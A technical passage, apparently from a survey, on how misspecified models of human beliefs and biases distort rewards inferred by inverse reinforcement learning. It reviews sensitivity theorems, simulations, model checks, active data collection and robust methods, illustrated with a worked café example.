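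Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model of behaviour can guarantee a distance below 1 if the observed policy differs even slightly from the one the model predicts. Requiring every reward to have the same overall size does not help, because nearly all of that size can lie in parts of the reward that do not affect choices. An analyst with the right model but a finite record also sees a slightly inaccurate policy, so by this demanding standard correct beliefs do not give a guarantee either.

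Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the rewards can remove the troublesome pairs, provided that the true reward satisfies the restriction. For example, an analyst may know that a closed café is worth 0. A person who believes the café has a 51% chance of being open and goes on 73% of mornings then has u = 3.92. If the analyst assumes that the person believes the chance is 50%, the analyst infers u = 4, an error of 2%.

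But a restriction can also create sensitivity where there was none. Suppose a person is certain that A is open, values A at 3 and B at 1, and is twice as noisy as the analyst assumes. The analyst already knows B's value. The person's log-odds of choosing A are half of 3 − 1, which is 1, so the analyst infers u = 2 for A. If A is open on 40% of mornings, a trip to A is worth 1.2, but the analyst puts it at 0.8 and recommends B. Halving both rewards, to 1.5 and 0.5, would have absorbed the extra noise and given the right advice, but the analyst can't do this with B fixed at 1.

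### When the error stays in proportion

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It assumes that the reward has a known form with parameters θ, and that the right model of the person would identify those parameters uniquely. It then compares the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters with the divergence D between the person's policy and the one that the analyst's model predicts for the true reward.

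A small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, for every reward and in every state, and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones. Yet the squared error in the reward inferred for this person exceeds half of the largest value possible.

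In one published example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, determines whether they prefer low or high numbers. The analyst sees one choice, at the very top of the range, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact, the person's θ is close to 0, but they have a bias that makes them a billion times more likely than the analyst's model predicts to pick a number in a tiny band around the one they picked. The band can be arbitrarily narrow, so the bias barely changes the overall policy, but it completely changes the inference because the only recorded action lies inside the band.

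Hong and colleagues do not expect such people to exist. The theorem constructs the person after the data have been collected, with a bias on exactly the recorded actions and only at the true reward.

Their positive result rules out these constructions by requiring policies to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that, as θ varies, the log-probability of every action curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with some curvature c. They then show that

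average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

where θ̃ is the inferred reward and the average is over possible sets of data. With unlimited data, a short argument shows why. Let L(θ) be the average surprise, −log π, of the person's choices under the assumed model. The fit θ̃ minimises L, so the curvature implies that L(θ*) − L(θ̃) is at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². But L(θ*) − L(θ̃) is also the divergence at the true reward minus the divergence at the fitted one. It therefore cannot exceed D, and rearranging gives the bound.

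In the café example, suppose the person has p = 0.5 and u = 4, and the analyst assumes p = 0.6. At the true u, the model predicts 80% of trips to A instead of 73%, so D is 0.0147. If u can lie anywhere between 0 and 8, the smallest curvature is 0.0077, and the error in u is at most 2. The analyst infers 3.33, an error of 0.67. If u could be as high as 20, the bound would rise to 70, which is wider than the whole range of u. The curvature is almost zero near u = 20, because a person who is nearly certain to choose A would behave much the same if they liked it a little more. The guarantee therefore depends on restricting the range of rewards as much as on accurate beliefs.

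Log-concavity roughly requires that once an action becomes less appealing as the reward parameter rises, it does not become more appealing again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a small grid where this fails, because going up is best when the parameter is low or high but not in between. They acknowledge that an analyst who relies on the bound when its conditions don't hold could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

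### What the bound says about beliefs and myopia

To connect the bound to false beliefs, Hong and colleagues work out how large D can be when the person is soft-optimal but plans with the wrong dynamics or discount factor:

wrong dynamics: D ≤ 2|A|·r·Δ / (1 − γ)²

wrong discount factor: D ≤ 2|A|·r·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

Here |A| is the number of actions, r is the largest size of any reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the analyst's and the person's discount factors. Δ is the largest gap between the two sets of dynamics for any action, measured by summing the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. Putting five percentage points of probability on the wrong outcome therefore gives Δ = 0.1.

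Both bounds go to zero as the analyst's model improves, but the numbers are not reassuring. With 4 actions, rewards up to 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and Δ = 0.1, the first bound is

2 × 4 × 1 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 80 nats

In that setting, any two soft-optimal policies are at most about 21 nats apart, whatever each person believes. A model that predicted a random choice among the four actions would be at most 1.4 nats from any policy. An analyst with nearly correct beliefs thus gets a weaker guarantee than one who assumes the person picks at random. The myopia bound is similarly weak, at 7.3 nats when the person's discount factor is 0.89 and the analyst assumes 0.9. To bound the squared error in the reward, the analyst would have to multiply either figure by 2/c.

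These bounds are loose because they assume that the error in every state is in the most harmful direction and accumulates over the whole future. In the café, overestimating a probability by 0.1 produced a divergence of only 0.0147. The corollaries establish that better beliefs eventually lead to better inferred rewards, but finding out how good the beliefs must be requires simulating the particular problem.

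### Grids, landers and ten people

Hong and colleagues simulated people crossing grids of 8 by 4 squares to reach a goal worth 3, past lava traps and a closer stopping point worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The simulated people either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too heavily. The analyst assumed their beliefs were correct and inferred the goal's value, considering only values between 1 and 4. The calculations used the exact policies instead of samples, so the results had no sampling error.

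On all three grids, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the two policies. On one grid, both the reward error and the divergence rose much faster with the error in the dynamics than they did on the other two. How much a false belief changes behaviour therefore predicts the reward error better than how false the belief is. For example, someone may be badly wrong about the lava on a route they would never take, and the mistake would not change what they do.

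The same pattern appeared in a version of Lunar Lander where the unknown reward was the position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines would accelerate the craft sideways. Others had not finished learning the game. In both cases, small divergences accompanied small errors in the inferred position.

Finally, the researchers collected landings from 10 people, who tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity, and trained a network to imitate the pooled recordings. The analyst's model began as a near-optimal pilot and then copied this "human" policy a growing share of the time. The inferred position of the pad improved steadily as that share rose, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

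Each improved model in this last test blended the old model with the policy that generated the data, so the sequence was bound to end at the truth. A researcher who replaces one theory of human error with a better one doesn't produce such a blend. Pooling ten people also hides the differences between them. In every experiment, the analyst had to find a single number within a known range, which excludes the pairs of rewards on which Skalse and Abate's theorems depend.

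### Biased people can reveal more

Chan and colleagues, whose formulas for optimism and the illusion of control appeared earlier, compared the harm from modelling a bias wrongly with the harm from the bias itself. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward and researchers cannot choose which biases a person has.

The main test used 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, so the analyst had 64 candidate reward functions. The simulated people departed from perfect planning in one of eight ways: noise, the illusion of control, optimism or pessimism, a distorted sense of gains and losses, attention only to the best moment, and three forms of short-sightedness. The analyst saw up to 30 steps of behaviour and computed the exact posterior over the candidates. The score was the log loss, −log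 of the posterior probability of the true reward, so lower is better.

When the analyst knew the person's bias exactly, seven of the eight kinds of bias, all except the distorted sense of gains and losses, could make behaviour more informative than a perfect planner's. Strong optimism helped most. A perfect planner makes the same choice under many different rewards, but an optimist may risk a dangerous route only if the prize at the end is large enough, so the choice reveals the size of the prize.

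A driving simulation shows the effect. The analyst had to tell four rewards apart by watching a driver merge. A uniform guess among the four has a log loss of 1.386.

| How far ahead the driver planned | Log loss | Information gained, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 |

The driver who looked furthest ahead merged between the other cars regardless of what that driver wanted, so the analyst learned almost nothing about the reward. The more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, so their behaviour gave some indication of how much they valued speed. Chan and colleagues also prove that in some problems a perfect planner's behaviour carries no information about the reward, while a soft-optimal chooser's policy determines it completely. For example, if someone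 prefers A to B, only their occasional choices of B indicate how strong the preference is.

These comparisons slightly overstate how much the biases help. The researchers picked the best strength for each bias after seeing the results, and many other strengths made inference worse. The baseline was a planner with no noise, and a planner with ordinary noise and no bias also beat it.

This approach depends on the analyst having the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as merely noisy, the results were often worse than if they had kept the prior. But an analyst who knew the kind of bias and had its size wrong often still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Modelling a person with a fixed planning horizon as someone with a low discount factor, or the reverse, also gave better results than assuming noisy rationality, even though it was the wrong kind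 of short-sightedness.

The café example shows that an inference can be worse than making none, and how much an approximate belief can help. Suppose the true values are p = 0.25 and u = 8, the analyst considers u = 2, 4 and 8 equally likely, and the person goes to A on seven mornings out of ten.

| Belief that the analyst attributes to the person | Posterior probability of u = 8 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
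| 0.25 (correct) | 64% | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 49% | 0.72 |
| None, keeping the prior | 33% | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 3.75 |
| 1 | about 1 in 3 million | 14.9 |

If A is always open, the bottom row represents the usual assumption that people are noisy but well informed. Ten mornings are enough to make the analyst almost certain of a false conclusion. Guessing 0.5 is far better than assuming 1, in line with Chan and colleagues' finding, but still worse than ignoring the data. An analyst should therefore compare a belief family with the prior as well as with the standard model.

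### Why the results differ

The theorems and simulations do not contradict each other, because they concern different rewards, different measures of error and different cases.

| Result | Rewards allowed | Measure of error | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and Abate's theorems on beliefs and discounting | All | How differently two rewards rank policies | The worst reward |
| Hong and colleagues' negative theorem | A known form | Distance between parameters | The worst person, chosen to fit the data |
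| Hong and colleagues' bound | A known form, with enough curvature | Distance between parameters | The average over data |
| Chan and colleagues' simulations | A short list | Probability given to the true reward | The average over rewards and environments |

How much a wrong belief distorts the inferred reward depends most on the class of rewards considered. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, for several agents acting together, that when the dynamics are slightly wrong, each reward compatible with the behaviour under the correct dynamics is close to one compatible under the wrong dynamics. For a soft-optimal person, this follows from the formula in the section on identification, where every compatible reward is log π(a | s) + V(s) minus the discounted average of V under M. If V is fixed, changing the belief changes the reward only through that average.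 If V varies by no more than 10 between states, γ is 0.9 and the analyst misplaces 5% of the probability, no reward changes by more than 0.45.

In the example with 51% and 50%, the true values are 100 and −100, and the nearby values 102 and −98 fit the mistaken belief exactly. The analyst goes wrong by choosing other values that also fit, such as 2 and 2, which the behaviour does not rule out. The inferred reward is therefore far from the true one because the set of values that fit was already too large. The small error in belief only removes the guarantee that all members of the set give the same advice.

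Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' measure of error because two sets of parameters can be close and still rank policies in opposite orders. They also object to the assumption of a unique best fit, which fails in most real problems. Hong and colleagues concede both points in part. They compare parameters because some new environments will amplify even a small disagreement between two rewards, so no one can limit the loss without knowing where the reward will be used. Skalse and Abate make a similar argument. Their longer article cites Chan and colleagues' simulations as evidence that the error falls when the model of the person improves.

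The optimistic results apply if the reward has only a few parameters in a limited range and the helper will use the inferred reward in situations like those the analyst observed. Correcting a person's false belief takes the helper outside those situations. A nearly correct belief family can then lead to poor advice, unless the restrictions on the reward already determine the values that the person's old choices did not reveal.

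### When the learner's own model is inexact

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) traces step by step how an error in beliefs passes into a learned reward. The learner infers a reward from people's comparisons between pairs of recorded episodes. It cannot see the true state in those episodes, so it estimates the state from observations, using an approximate model of how the state changes and what observations it produces. The error is in the learner's model, while the people comparing the episodes judge them by correct beliefs.

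The first step is from the model to the beliefs. A Bayesian learner with a slightly wrong model makes a new error at every observation, and the errors could build up. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay limited if the world is forgetful enough. Let κ₁ be the smallest overlap between the predictions for the next state from any two current states, and κ₂ the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. Both lie between 0 and 1. Define

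α = (1 − κ₁)(4 − 3κ₂)

If α is below 1, the average error in the learner's beliefs is at most the single-step error divided by 1 − α. With κ₁ = 0.8 and κ₂ = 0.5, α is 0.5, so the average error is at most twice the single-step error. Lowering κ₁ to 0.7 raises α to 0.75, and the average error can then reach four times the single-step error.

The second step is from the beliefs to the reward, which is a weighted sum of known features. The bound on the error in the weights has three parts:

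- a sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons;
- an error from the learner's mistaken beliefs;
- an error from the regularisation that keeps the estimate stable.

With the regularisation that Zolnouri and Cayci recommend, the last two parts together shrink with the square root of the belief error, so halving them requires cutting the belief error to a quarter. Collecting more comparisons does not reduce them. Similarly, in the café example, thousands of extra mornings only narrowed the margin around the pseudo-true value, which was the wrong answer. The bound is an upper limit, so the real error may be smaller.

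The constants in the bound are again large. One grows exponentially with the length of the episodes and the size of the rewards, and it multiplies the bound by nearly 500 million for episodes of 10 steps with features and weights of size up to 1. Zolnouri and Cayci's synthetic experiments match the predicted pattern, but this is better evidence for how the errors scale than for how large they are.

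The theorem does not directly cover people with false beliefs. Its first step would not carry over, because it assumes that the observations come from the same model as the raters' beliefs, which is untrue for a mistaken person. The second step might, because it needs only a limit on the gap between the beliefs behind the judgements and the beliefs the learner uses, whatever causes that gap. The theorem also sets no limit on how far errors can build up when a hidden fact never changes, such as whether a noodle shop has closed for good, because κ₁ is then 0 and α is at least 1.

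## Testing the family and deciding when to collect data instead

An analyst cannot check an inferred reward against the true one, because nobody can directly observe what a person wants. The analyst can only compare predicted behaviour with real behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on learning human values, argue that this is a weak test, because two models can predict what people do almost equally well and still imply different values.

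### Good predictions and wrong values

Some of their examples involve missing information, like the trip to the closed café. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. Another person keeps forgetting a password and resetting it. A model that leaves no room for forgetting can explain this only as a wish to reset passwords.

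In a third example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to her choices, fixing the disutility of the work at 1 and inferring how much she values finishing. The first model assumes that she plans perfectly apart from noise. After six days of delay, it gives a very high probability that she values finishing less than avoiding the work. When she completes the task on the last day, the model treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. The second model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, and it never gives a high probability that she doesn't care about finishing.

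Long plans make the problem worse. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boredom predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets the details slightly wrong, and so mispredicts two days, scores only 98%.

Scoring probabilities instead of counting correct guesses helps, since a model that includes the goal should predict the details of the work better. But that model still has to be quite accurate. If a model without the goal gives boring work a probability of 99% every day, the model with the goal must give the person's actual choices an average probability of about 95% to beat it. Steinhardt and Evans also note that, historically, language models that treated text as a simple sequence predicted the next word better than models built on the tree structure that linguists find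 in sentences.

The available records often omit the most informative day. Internet companies have many short snapshots of different people, and their long-term records of any one person mainly cover what that person does online. They are likely to have a record of a student's visits to Wikipedia but may not have one of the exam that explains those visits.

Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is Bob, a smoker who would continue to smoke even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the risks or believe he would relapse whatever he did. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including many he will never face. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard methods would not find his true values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations. People who judge that Bob does not value smoking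 rely on what they know about addiction.

Predictive fit can therefore reject a belief family but cannot confirm one. A family may predict well only because its inferred reward and inferred mistake compensate for each other, as they did in Shah and colleagues' most predictive network.

### A wrong explanation of the café trips

Even rejecting a wrong family can take a lot of data. Suppose café A is open on 90% of mornings, but the café-goer believes it is open on half of them and values it at 4. They go there on 73% of ordinary mornings and 62% of bus mornings, when finding A closed lowers their utility by an extra 1.

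The analyst wrongly assumes that the person knows the true 90%. To explain why they don't go more often, the analyst blames discounting. The coffee comes only after a walk, so the person gives the outcome of the trip a weight d of at most 1. The model is then

log-odds on ordinary mornings = 0.9·d·u − 1

log-odds on bus mornings = d·(0.9·u − 0.1) − 1

With ordinary mornings alone, this family fits perfectly, since any d and u whose product is 2.22 give 73%. On bus mornings, the real log-odds fall from 1 to 0.5, but the modeled log-odds can fall by no more than 0.1, because the person in the model thinks A is rarely closed. With equal numbers of each kind of morning, the best fit sets d to 1 and u to about 2.0, which matches the overall rate of about 68% but predicts 69% on ordinary mornings and 67% on bus mornings.

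No prediction is wrong by more than five percentage points, but the inferred u is half the true value. To detect the error, the analyst can compare the two kinds of morning. The real rates differ by 10.9 points and the predicted rates by 2.2, which leaves a discrepancy of 8.7 points, or 0.087. After n mornings of each kind, the standard error of the observed difference is

√((0.73·0.27 + 0.62·0.38)/n)

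A test at the 5% level rejects the family when the discrepancy exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To reject it 80% of the time, the analyst needs a true discrepancy of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so

n = (0.73·0.27 + 0.62·0.38)·(2.8/0.087)² ≈ 450

That is 900 mornings in all, or nearly two and a half years of daily observation. With 100 mornings of each kind, the same test would reject the wrong family only about 26% of the time. An analyst who reports that a family "was not rejected" should also report how likely the test was to reject it if it were wrong.

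### Five checks

Psychologists face the same problem when they fit models to experimental data, and *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) offers them guidance. An analyst inferring rewards can use several of the usual checks but has to add one about advice.

The first is to simulate behaviour from the fitted model and compare it with the real record. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making*, a guide to a model of quick decisions, recommends checking whether the simulated data capture the important aspects of the real behaviour. The result depends on which aspect is compared. In the café example, the overall share of trips to A would match almost exactly, because the fitting procedure chose u to match it, but the difference in that share between the two kinds of morning would not match. With 450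 mornings of each kind, about 95% of simulated records would show a difference between −4 and 8 percentage points, while the expected real difference is 11.

The second check is to predict situations that the analyst left out of the fit. If the analyst fits the model with the wrong family to ordinary mornings and then predicts bus mornings, the model gives at least 71%, while the real rate is 62%. Holding out a random tenth of the ordinary mornings would not expose this error, because the wrong family predicts those mornings perfectly. For the person with the boring job, a good test would be a day when a shortcut to the goal appears, because someone who enjoys boredom would ignore it.

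Next, the analyst should look for parameters stuck at their limits. Here d is at its maximum of 1, a sign that discounting cannot fully explain the data. The guide to decision models treats such floor and ceiling effects as evidence that the allowed range may be too narrow, but widening it can be a mistake. If d could take any value, the best fit would be d = 5 with u = 0.44, which reproduces both rates exactly but moves u even further from the true 4. A weight of 5 on a delayed outcome is also not discounting. If a limit follows from what the parameter means, hitting it is evidence against the family, and the analyst should not remove the limit to improve the fit.

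The fourth check is to refit the same record under rival families. The analyst first needs to know whether this comparison can tell the families apart. *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* reports 200 simulations with as many simulated people as the experiment had real ones. Data were generated from each candidate model, and every model was fitted to the results to see whether the one that had produced the data fitted best. The paper also checks that the chosen model could recover known parameter values. If simulated data cannot separate two families, the real record cannot either, and the analyst should keep both.

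A rival explanation can also change the reward instead of the belief. Suppose the person knows that A is open on 90% of mornings, but the penalty for missing the bus is 5 instead of 1. With u = 2.22, the log-odds are again exactly 1 and 0.5. This explanation fits as well as the true one, however many mornings the analyst observes. Only the reward restriction, which sets the penalty at 1, excludes it, so the analyst should ask how they know that figure.

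The last check is whether the recommended action changes. The table shows what a trip to A on an ordinary morning is really worth under each explanation, given that A is open 90% of the time.

| Explanation | u | Predicted trips on ordinary and bus mornings | Worth of a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes A is open half the time | 4 | 73% and 62% | 3.6 |
| Knows the hours, discounts the trip | 2.0 | 69% and 67% | 1.8 |
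| Knows the hours, gives the trip a weight of 5 | 0.44 | 73% and 62% | 0.4 |
| Knows the hours, loses 5 by missing the bus | 2.2 | 73% and 62% | 2.0 |

A large enough record would rule out the second row, and the third is inconsistent with what discounting means, which leaves the first and last. Their estimates of how much the person likes A differ by a factor of nearly two, but under both, a friend should recommend A over café B, which is worth 1.

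### When the assumption is good enough

If every family that passes the checks supports the same action, the analyst can keep the assumption and act. If not, they should collect the observation on which those families' predictions differ most.

The rule applies to one decision at a time. Suppose a new café C opens, and we know it is worth 2.5 to the person. The friend should then recommend A if the first row is right and C if the last row is, so the data that were enough to choose between A and B are no longer enough. Rawat and Rust describe a similar pattern in economics, where some predictions about a changed environment are the same under every reward that fits the data, even though the data don't identify the reward.

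Agreement is stricter than necessary when the stakes are small. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, replace the yes-or-no question with a quantity. Let F be the set of rewards that fit everything the analyst knows, and let L(R, x) be the loss from choosing action x when the true reward is R. They define the uninformativeness of the data for a decision as

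I = minₓ max_{R in F} L(R, x)

The uninformativeness is the worst loss that the most cautious choice could bring. It is 0 for the choice between A and B. Between A and C, the loss is at most 0.5 from recommending A and at most 1.1 from recommending C, so the uninformativeness is 0.5. If the friend can accept a loss of 0.5, they can recommend A without further data. If not, they need more information, which is worth at most 0.5 per morning in the worst case.

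The rule has two weaknesses. First, it covers only the families that the analyst thought of. Agreement among three versions of the same mistake is weak evidence, so the rivals should include at least one that explains the behavior by what the person wants instead of by false beliefs. Second, the rule depends on how the analyst decides that a family has survived. With a short record, almost every family survives, so the analyst will collect more data or be more cautious. An analyst who drops families because they fit slightly worse will see agreement too early.

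### Choosing what to observe

"Disagree most" has a standard definition, the expected information gain. It measures how much an answer would reduce the analyst's uncertainty on average:

gain = H(explanation) − average of H(explanation | answer)

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely explanations and 0 once the analyst knows which is right. In *Active Inference with People*, Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) use this quantity to pick each question during an experiment. Estimating participants' ability this way took 30–40% fewer trials than with a fixed design.

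In the café example, the two surviving explanations are that the person misjudges the hours and that they hate missing the bus. Another bus morning has a gain of 0 because both explanations predict 62%, and making the bus twice as important doesn't help because both then predict 50%. A morning with a reliable sign showing that A is open is better. The first explanation then predicts a trip to A 95% of the time and the second 77%, for a gain of about 0.05 bits. The analyst could also use the betting probe from the section on identification, and offer a choice between a 70% chance of a prize and the same prize if A turns out to be open. Someone who believes that A is open half the time should take the 70% chance, and someone who knows the hours should bet on the café. If the person answers without noise, one question gains the full 1 bit. This takes fewer probes than the 25 that matched a fairly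 confident prior on p earlier, because the analyst only has to separate 0.5 from 0.9.

Bob's case is harder because both theories about him predict the same smoking behavior. The analyst could ask him to bet on whether other people relapse after treatment, which would show whether he underestimates the risk of relapse. If his beliefs turned out to be accurate, the analyst still wouldn't know whether he values smoking. Steinhardt and Evans mention another kind of evidence, the choices people make after taking time to think, consulting experts or trying the options. Using this evidence assumes that reflection brings choices closer to values.

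In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) aim questions at what earlier data left unresolved. For example, a person teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the coffee away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. Their method identifies the features that the demonstrations covered poorly, discards what the demonstrations implied about them, and asks for the comparisons with the highest information gain. In simulation, this beat the standard approach by up to 30.8% when only a few questions were allowed.

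Explanations can also tell the person which features to think about when answering, which improved the inferred rewards in a user study. The model then assumes that the person ignores every other feature. If someone prefers a route partly because it avoids a laptop, and the explanation didn't mention the laptop, the model will attribute the preference to the wrong feature. An analyst who uses such explanations therefore has one more assumption to test.

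### Choosing where to watch

An analyst may be able to choose the environment instead of the question. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies how to do this when demonstrations are expensive but changing the environment is cheap. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment with the largest value of

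g = max over v of (information about v from one more demonstration there) / (information about v so far)

Here v is any direction in which the reward parameters could change, such as "coffee matters more and walking matters less". An environment scores highly if behaviour there would depend strongly on a difference in rewards that earlier demonstrations revealed little about. After the first phase, the loss from using the inferred reward in any of these environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are available.

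In one experiment, the researchers generated sets of 100 mazes with the same three goals and different walls. A version of the method that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as 100 spread evenly over the mazes. The full method caught up with that version after about 60 demonstrations, so the first phase seems longer than necessary. Selecting environments made no difference when they all revealed the same information. The method also cannot remove errors in directions that none of the available environments reveal, however many demonstrations it uses. Only a wider set of environments would reduce those errors.

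The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert knew this and wandered at random, which showed that all reachable squares were worth the same. A real person might not know that the goals were blocked and would walk towards their favourite one, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the squares along the way were valuable. The guarantees assume that the demonstrator plans with the real dynamics of each environment. They still roughly hold for people who are slightly suboptimal, but a false belief about a new maze can lead to large errors. With people, the analyst should therefore prefer environments that the person knows well, or check what they believe about each one before interpreting their behaviour.

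### Feedback that separates goals from beliefs

The form of the feedback can also affect how much people's beliefs get mixed into the learned reward. People often judge a step by what they expect it to lead to, so a reward learned from their judgements can contain their beliefs about how to reach a goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a simple example in which mixing even a slight amount of such beliefs into the reward causes severe failure when a system optimises it.

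Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a way to keep the two apart when people compare short pieces of behaviour. They assume that a person scores each piece by

Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

Each piece's score is the total reward r for the steps shown plus V(s_T), which is what the person expects to follow from the final state s_T and may be wrong. The log-odds of preferring one piece to another are the difference between their scores. A chess player may like a sequence that ends with the capture of a queen because of what they expect afterwards. The model can represent that expectation in V and include only winning in r. Fitting r and V together recovers both, because every state on the path contributes to the total reward but only the last one contributes to V.

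The method was tested on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach one corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One knew that the walls were solid, while the other believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so rated all the corners highly. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expectations about the future were larger relative to the rewards.

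It was faster when both pieces ended in the same state, because V then cancels and the comparison depends on r alone. The analyst could ask the café-goer to compare two finished mornings that end at the same desk at nine o'clock, one with coffee at A and one with coffee at B. The log-odds of preferring the first are u − 1, whatever the person believes about opening hours. This comparison is as informative about u as the morning with the sign, and the analyst does not have to wait for such a morning to occur.

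The method relies on people judging pieces of behaviour in the assumed way. Marklund and Van Roy show that it also works if people ignore the future entirely, since V is then zero. But it can fail if people with false beliefs judge each decision against the best one available. It may also fail if false beliefs affect how people judge the route itself. When Shaheen and colleagues had volunteers compare routes for an elf, the volunteers' belief that the ground was slippery had this effect, and a shared end point would not cancel it.

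### Acting without more data

When the person is unavailable, the decision is urgent or the only informative test would be harmful, the analyst can choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the remaining rewards. That loss is Lazzati and Metelli's uninformativeness. In the choice between A and C, the analyst would choose A. Lazzati and Metelli contrast this with the usual practice of picking one reward that fits and acting as if it were true, which doesn't show how bad the result could be.

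Caution works only if the set of surviving explanations is reasonably small. Skalse and Abate's sensitivity theorems depend on rewards that fit the same behaviour but give opposite advice. If the analyst allows rewards of any size, every action has a terrible worst case. Cautious action therefore needs restrictions on the reward as much as inference does. An analyst who has probabilities for the surviving explanations may prefer to minimise the average loss, since hardly anyone may take the worst case seriously.

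Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, apply caution to the dynamics. An expert acts in one environment, and a learner must use the demonstrations in another whose dynamics differ by an unknown amount. For a standard method, they prove that the mismatch costs the learner at most

γ·r·Δ / (1 − γ)²

where r is the largest size of any reward and Δ is the gap between the two sets of dynamics, measured as in Hong and colleagues' bound. With γ = 0.9, r = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the limit is 9, when no policy can earn more than 10 in total.

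Their small example shows where the loss comes from. One action leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and another leads to a bad state, which gives −1. The expert always takes the good action, but in its environment that action fails 10% of the time and leads to the bad state. In the learner's environment, the good action always works. A standard learner tries to visit states as often as the expert did, so it takes the bad action 10% of the time. With γ = 0.9, this lowers its expected return by 1.8 from a possible 9.

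The robust method trains the learner against an opponent who takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst possible move. This prepares the learner for every set of dynamics within a certain distance of its own. The procedure alternates between two steps. One adjusts the reward so that the learner and opponent together visit states as often as the expert did, and the other recomputes what each of them would do. If α is 0.9 in the example, the opponent accounts for all the visits to the bad state, the learner always takes the good action, and the loss disappears.

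The analyst has to choose α, and Viano and colleagues recommend setting 1 − α to half the estimated gap between the two sets of dynamics. In their grid experiments, too small a value of 1 − α left the learner exposed to the mismatch, and too large a value made it somewhat overcautious. The robust method did better than the standard one as the mismatch grew, but could do slightly worse when it was small. Their main comparisons use whichever α performed best, but an analyst who doesn't know the true reward could not have identified that α.

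This method also addresses a problem other than false belief. In its setting, the expert understands their environment, and the recorded outcomes come from the dynamics they planned with. When a person is mistaken, their choices come from M but the outcomes come from T, so matching how often they visited each state would copy the consequences of their mistake. To protect against a wrong belief family, the analyst should apply the same caution to M before inferring rewards. This means letting M vary over the beliefs that survived the checks, inferring the rewards that fit each one, and choosing an action that does tolerably well under all of them.
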